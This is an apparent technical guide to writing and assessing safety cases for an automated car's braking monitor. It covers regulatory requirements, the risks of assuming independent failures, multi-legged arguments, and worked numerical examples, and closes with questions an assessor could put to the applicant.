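As adopted in 2022, Annex III of the regulation requires manufacturers to notify the authority of changes to the sensors or their installation, and these changes are then subject to further assessment. A software change that alters a unit's function requires a new version identification. The authority also tests how the system reacts to a fault in any individual unit. This test is a form of fault injection and does not measure how often a working controller and a working monitor miss the same obstacle.

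Another provision, more useful for judging a monitor, requires a manufacturer whose design relies on a backup or on a different means of performing a function to explain the built-in checks and define "the resulting limits of effectiveness". An assessor could reasonably ask here for the coverage figure and the controller version it applies to. In March 2026, the European Commission (2026) amended Annex III and added a separate annex for automated valet parking.

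According to GlobalAutoRegs, the new UN regulation on automated driving, No. 185, is not yet in force, and China's mandatory standard applies to new vehicle types only from July 2027. In a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the UN drafting group explains that the new rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The wording of the safety case will therefore matter a great deal when a manufacturer updates the controller. If it states that the monitor catches 95% of the dangerous failures of controller version 4.2, rather than 95% of dangerous failures in general, readers can see that version 4.3 needs a new figure.

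## Combining design arguments and operating records in a safety case

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) built safety case templates for Dstl, a British defence research laboratory, from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is an assertion about the system, such as "the monitor triggers braking in time". Evidence is factual material, such as test results. An argument explains why the evidence, or a group of smaller claims, is enough to establish the claim.

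A safety argument often depends on a further assertion, called a side claim, that its premises together support its conclusion. If a developer argues that a car is safe because its controller, monitor and brakes each have certain properties, the side claim is that these properties together make the car safe. Assumptions about independence usually enter here, and they are easy to overlook because authors often leave side claims out of an outline to keep it short, as Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) explains that confidence in a conclusion depends on the reasoning step as well as on the premises. For example, a developer can have excellent evidence for two failure rates but no justification for multiplying them as if the failures were independent.

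A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a confirmed joint failure. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence does not support the claim, such as the discovery that nobody checked the demands without an alarm. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) compares the search for defeaters to the search for hazards in a safety-critical system. If the developer can't refute or mitigate a defeater, it may stay in the case as a residual doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that the method leaves practitioners to decide how much evidence is enough.

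### A claim that evidence could refute

One of the example claims by Bloomfield and colleagues is that "Sensor failures have been observed to be independent with 90% confidence". Littlewood and Povyakalo heard similar statements from safety engineers and regulators, who based them on their knowledge of how a system was built. No record can support a claim of exact independence, and the statement also leaves out the versions and the conditions of use. A better claim for the braking monitor would be:

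> When controller 4.2 drives with monitor 1.3 on motorways, at speeds up to 100 km/h and without fog, joint failures occur less than once per million hours on average. Confidence in this claim is at least 90%.

The safety case must also define fog and joint failure. For example, it could define fog as visibility below 200 metres, and a joint failure as an event in which the controller does not brake for an obstacle in the lane and the monitor raises its alarm too late.

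This claim limits joint failures directly, so it can be stated without the word "independent". It is also easy to test. If the claim were true, the chance of three or more joint failures in the first 100,000 hours would be about 1 in 6,500, so three would be enough to reject it.

### What the analysis and the record each contribute

A design analysis can remove common causes that are too rare for a trial to reveal, but it does not measure how often the components still fail together. A checked operating record gives a limit on that rate, including failures from causes that nobody thought of. A single joint failure can also refute the analysis if the analysts had ruled out its cause, although a record without joint failures cannot confirm that they found every cause.

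*Assurance 2.0* recommends asking how well the same evidence would support the opposite claim. A competent team would probably complete its checklist whether joint failures occurred once in a million hours or ten times as often, so a completed checklist is weak evidence of the rate. A record of the monitor catching 400 out of 400 controller failures is more informative, because a monitor that misses 1% of failures would have less than a 2% chance of catching them all.

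### Arguments with two legs

Engineers sometimes support one claim with two different arguments, or "legs", in the hope that one will hold if the other fails. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) analyses a simplified case in which a system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) must be below 10⁻³. In the testing leg, the system handles thousands of demands and an "oracle", the procedure that judges each response, finds no failure. In the verification leg, engineers establish that the system satisfies its specification.

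A single misunderstanding of the task can make both the oracle and the specification wrong. Littlewood and Wright make the worst-case assumptions that a wrong oracle never reveals a failure and that every system passes verification against a wrong specification.

In one favourable example, either leg of the argument alone leaves 12% doubt about the claim, and the two together leave 4.5%. This is a substantial reduction, but smaller than an assessor would expect from multiplying the two doubts, which gives 1.4%.

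Another example shows the effect of a misunderstanding shared by the specification and the oracle. The assessor believes the specification has an 80% chance of being right, and the system passes verification and 4,602 tests. If the oracle is certain to be right even when the specification is wrong, the remaining doubt is 0.022%. If the oracle is certain to be wrong whenever the specification is wrong, the same evidence leaves a doubt of 9.8%, about 450 times higher.

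Littlewood and Wright also found a case in which adding good news from a second leg lowers confidence:

| Evidence | Confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻³ | Probability that the specification is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 0.03% |
| Successful verification | 96.6% | 3.9% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% | 0.04% |
| Both | 96.7% | 3.7% |

Testing and verification each raise confidence when used as the only leg of the argument. But an assessor who already has the test results should become less confident on learning that the verification succeeded, with doubt rising from 0.04% to 3.3%.

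This follows from the numbers in the example. The assessor believes that only about 1% of systems built to a correct specification would be perfect, and an imperfect system almost never passes verification against a correct specification. Every system passes against a wrong one. A pass is therefore a reason to suspect the specification. It is also a reason to suspect the tests, because the assessor believes that a wrong specification nearly always comes with a wrong oracle.

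Littlewood and Wright say that some of these beliefs seem unrealistic, such as initial near certainty that the specification is right. They take no position on whether the effect occurs when real experts judge real systems. They also found no example in which successful tests lowered the confidence gained from verification, and proved that this cannot happen if the claim is that the system is perfect. Still, an argument with two legs can justify less confidence than one of them alone, whereas a system that fails only when both of its redundant channels fail is never less reliable than its better channel.

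For the braking monitor, the legs are the dependent failure analysis and the operating record. Suppose the analysts and the reviewers use the same safe-distance formula, which assumes a dry road. The analysts find nothing wrong with the monitor's trigger point, and the reviewers classify late braking on a wet road as timely. Both legs then support a false claim for the same reason. An assessor should list the assumptions behind each leg and check whether any are shared. The assessor should also be suspicious of an analysis that finds no common cause in a complicated design, because a poor checklist would produce the same result.

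### Published templates and where they assume independence

The monitor template by Bloomfield and colleagues is a good starting point for structuring a safety case. It covers a learned sensor with three kinds of guard, which check the environment, the sensor's internal state and its behaviour. The main claim depends on smaller claims about the sensor, the guards and the recovery actions. Bloomfield and colleagues stress that the important reasoning is in the side claim about how these parts work together.

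Their list of defeaters for this template includes a shared external system, such as satellite positioning, and situations that are difficult for both the sensor and the guard. As remedies, they suggest using different input data, running the guards on a separate computer, or explicitly allowing for dependence in the confidence calculation. A developer can copy these entries almost unchanged.

Some numerical examples elsewhere in the templates need more care. In one, two cameras each detect 85% of vehicles, and the example claims a 2% probability that both miss a vehicle. This is roughly 0.15 × 0.15, so it depends on the cameras missing vehicles independently. Bloomfield and colleagues expect the developer to demonstrate this independence from test results. Without such a demonstration, *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, recommends assuming only that two components fail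 together at most as often as the better one fails, which gives a limit of 15% for the cameras.

In another example, five independent sensors each detect 90% of objects, and a majority vote detects 99.1%. Bloomfield and colleagues say that claiming this figure requires evidence that the sensors fail independently or, more realistically, a limit on how dependent their failures are. If all five sensors always miss the same objects, the vote detects only 90%. If every missed object is missed by exactly three sensors, the vote detects 83%, which is worse than a single sensor.

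*Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) argues that independence is a substantive assumption and should not be made by default for convenience. However, reliability bounds calculated without any assumption about dependence can be too wide to use. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* gives the example of a chain of four components that must all work, each with a reliability of 75%. Without information about how their failures depend on each other, the guaranteed reliability of the chain is zero.

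The paper proposes measuring how often the components succeed or fail together and calculating the lowest reliability consistent with those measurements. In one test with four stages, using more of the joint measurements raised the guaranteed reliability from 0.25 to 0.41. The paper also warns against fitting a standard model of dependence to the data, because if the model is wrong, more data produce a narrower interval around the wrong value.

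### A modular argument for automatic braking

Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2021), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, work through a deliberately simple example. A car drives along a straight road at constant speed and must stop for stationary objects. The target is less than one collision per 100,000 km. The developer shows from road statistics that the car meets less than one object per 100 km, and from tests that the car fails to detect less than one object in 1,000 in time:

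0.01 objects per km × 0.001 misses per object = 10⁻⁵ collisions per km.

If the developer has 95% confidence in each limit, the two 5% doubts add up to at most 10%, so confidence in the result is at least 90%. With independent data sets, this would rise only to 90.25%.

Vaicenavicius and colleagues are equally cautious about repeated observations. The car estimates the distance to an object several times as it approaches, but a single cause may make every estimate wrong, so they give credit only for the best one. If the car made five estimates and each had a 10% chance of missing the object, they would take the chance that all five miss it to be 10%, rather than the 0.001% calculated by assuming independence.

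To prove that a car is unsafe, they instead assume that the errors are independent, since they expect any dependence to make the car less safe. If the car misses the target even under this assumption, the developer can stop testing and change the design. An assessor can apply the same check to a monitor. If the product of the primary component's and the monitor's failure probabilities exceeds the limit on joint failures, the claim needs evidence that the two tend to fail on different demands.

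A less obvious assumption of independence arises when the developer takes the number of objects from public statistics and the miss probability from separate experiments. Multiplying them is correct only if the experiments contain the same mix of conditions as the encounters on the road. Suppose that the car misses 0.05% of objects in ordinary weather and 1% in storms. Storms account for 5% of the distance but, because of fallen branches, 20% of the objects. An experiment with 5% of its trials in storms would give a miss probability of just under 0.1%, which meets the target, but the true probability is 0.24%.

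The example also treats false alarms as harmless, which Vaicenavicius and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. For cars with several sensors, they suggest that camera and lidar noise should be almost independent once the weather and the scene are fixed. The suggestion is plausible, but it does not cover faults in the software that interprets the two signals.

### A braking monitor that meets a modest claim

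The following example, with invented figures, returns to the claim of less than one joint failure per million hours. The developer has made every change recommended in the earlier analysis of the braking monitor, including a separate power supply, clock and calibration target. A trial fleet of 1,000 supervised cars then drives 11 hours a day for a year, about 4 million hours in total, and neither component changes during that time.

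Reviewers examine every alarm and every driver takeover. They also search the other recordings with software that neither component uses. They find 400 dangerous failures by the controller and no misses by the monitor. By the 3/k bound, the monitor misses less than 0.75% of the controller's failures. The controller fails once in 10,000 hours, so the upper bound on the rate of joint failures is 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

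The reviewers might have overlooked some joint failures. To test the reviewers, the developer stages 38 joint failures on a test track and hides the recordings among the others. The reviewers recognise all 38. If they recognised 90% of joint failures or fewer, the chance of this result would be less than 2%. Dividing the limit by 0.9 to allow for missed failures raises it to 8.3 × 10⁻⁷, which is still below one in a million.

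The assessor can now add up the doubts:

| Possible error | Doubt | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The fleet was lucky, and the true rate is above the limit | 5% | The 3/k bound |
| The reviewers recognise less than 90% of joint failures | 2% | The staged failures |
| The trial does not represent the intended use | 3% | Judgement |
| Total | 10% | |

The total supports the claimed confidence of 90%. (Treating 95% confidence as a 5% doubt is a shortcut. It is reasonable here because a Bayesian calculation that starts with all miss probabilities equally likely gives almost the same limit.)

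The design analysis matters most for judging the 3% doubt. If the analysts listed spray, low sun and dirty lenses as shared difficulties, the assessor can check how many hours the fleet spent in each. An assessor who raised the doubt to 10% would have only 83% confidence and should reject the claim as written.

One confirmed miss would also raise the limit to 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, leaving the claim unsupported until the fleet had driven for about four more months without another miss. If engineers traced the miss to a component that the analysts had wrongly recorded as separate, that part of the analysis would be false as well. Correcting the fault would then change the system, so the developer would have to justify using the old record.

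### A stronger claim without enough data

Suppose the developer instead claims less than one joint failure in 100 million hours (10⁻⁸ per hour). Under the 3/k bound, the monitor would have to catch 30,000 controller failures without a miss to support this claim. The trial fleet would need 75 years to record that many.

The developer might try to make up the difference with the design analysis, using Littlewood and Povyakalo's method for failures that are "not worse than independent". Suppose engineers replay recordings with dangerous commands inserted and establish that the monitor would fail in a randomly chosen hour with probability 10⁻⁵. If each hour counts as one demand, independence would give a joint failure probability of 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁹, a tenth of the probability claimed.

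After 4 million hours without a joint failure, the method supports the claim only if the assessor's initial doubt about "not worse than independent" is at most about 9%. A doubt this small would be hard to defend, because Littlewood and Povyakalo's estimate from Knight and Leveson's programs was 14%, and none of the object detectors that Nagao and Machida paired came close to independence. The trial does not settle the matter either. If the components failed together 100 times as often as independence predicts, the true rate would be ten times the claimed limit, but the fleet would still have a 67% chance of finishing the year without a joint failure. For an assessor with a doubt of 50%, the method gives an expected joint failure probability of up to 7 × 10⁻⁸, seven times the claimed limit. The assessor should reject the stronger claim, although the record contains no evidence that it is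 false.

### Questions for the applicant

1. Which versions of the controller, the monitor, the sensors and the map does the claim cover, and in which conditions of use?
2. How do you define a demand, a dangerous failure and a timely alarm, and did you write these definitions before looking at the data?
3. What observation would make you withdraw the claim, and how soon would you hear of it?
4. Where does the case multiply two probabilities, and what evidence justifies each multiplication?
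5. What happens to the result if the components fail together ten times as often as independence predicts?
6. Which common causes did the analysts find, which did you remove, and which did you only make rarer?
7. Which assumptions, documents and people do the design analysis and the operating record have in common?
8. How many dangerous failures of this controller version has this monitor version faced, and how many did it miss?
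9. How did reviewers look for failures on demands without an alarm, and how many planted failures did they overlook?
10. How many hours of the record come from each difficult condition that the analysts listed?
11. Which of the remaining doubts did you measure, which are judgements, and who made those judgements?
12. How often does the monitor raise a false alarm, and what harm could needless braking cause?
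13. Which of these answers will you have to replace when you retrain the controller?
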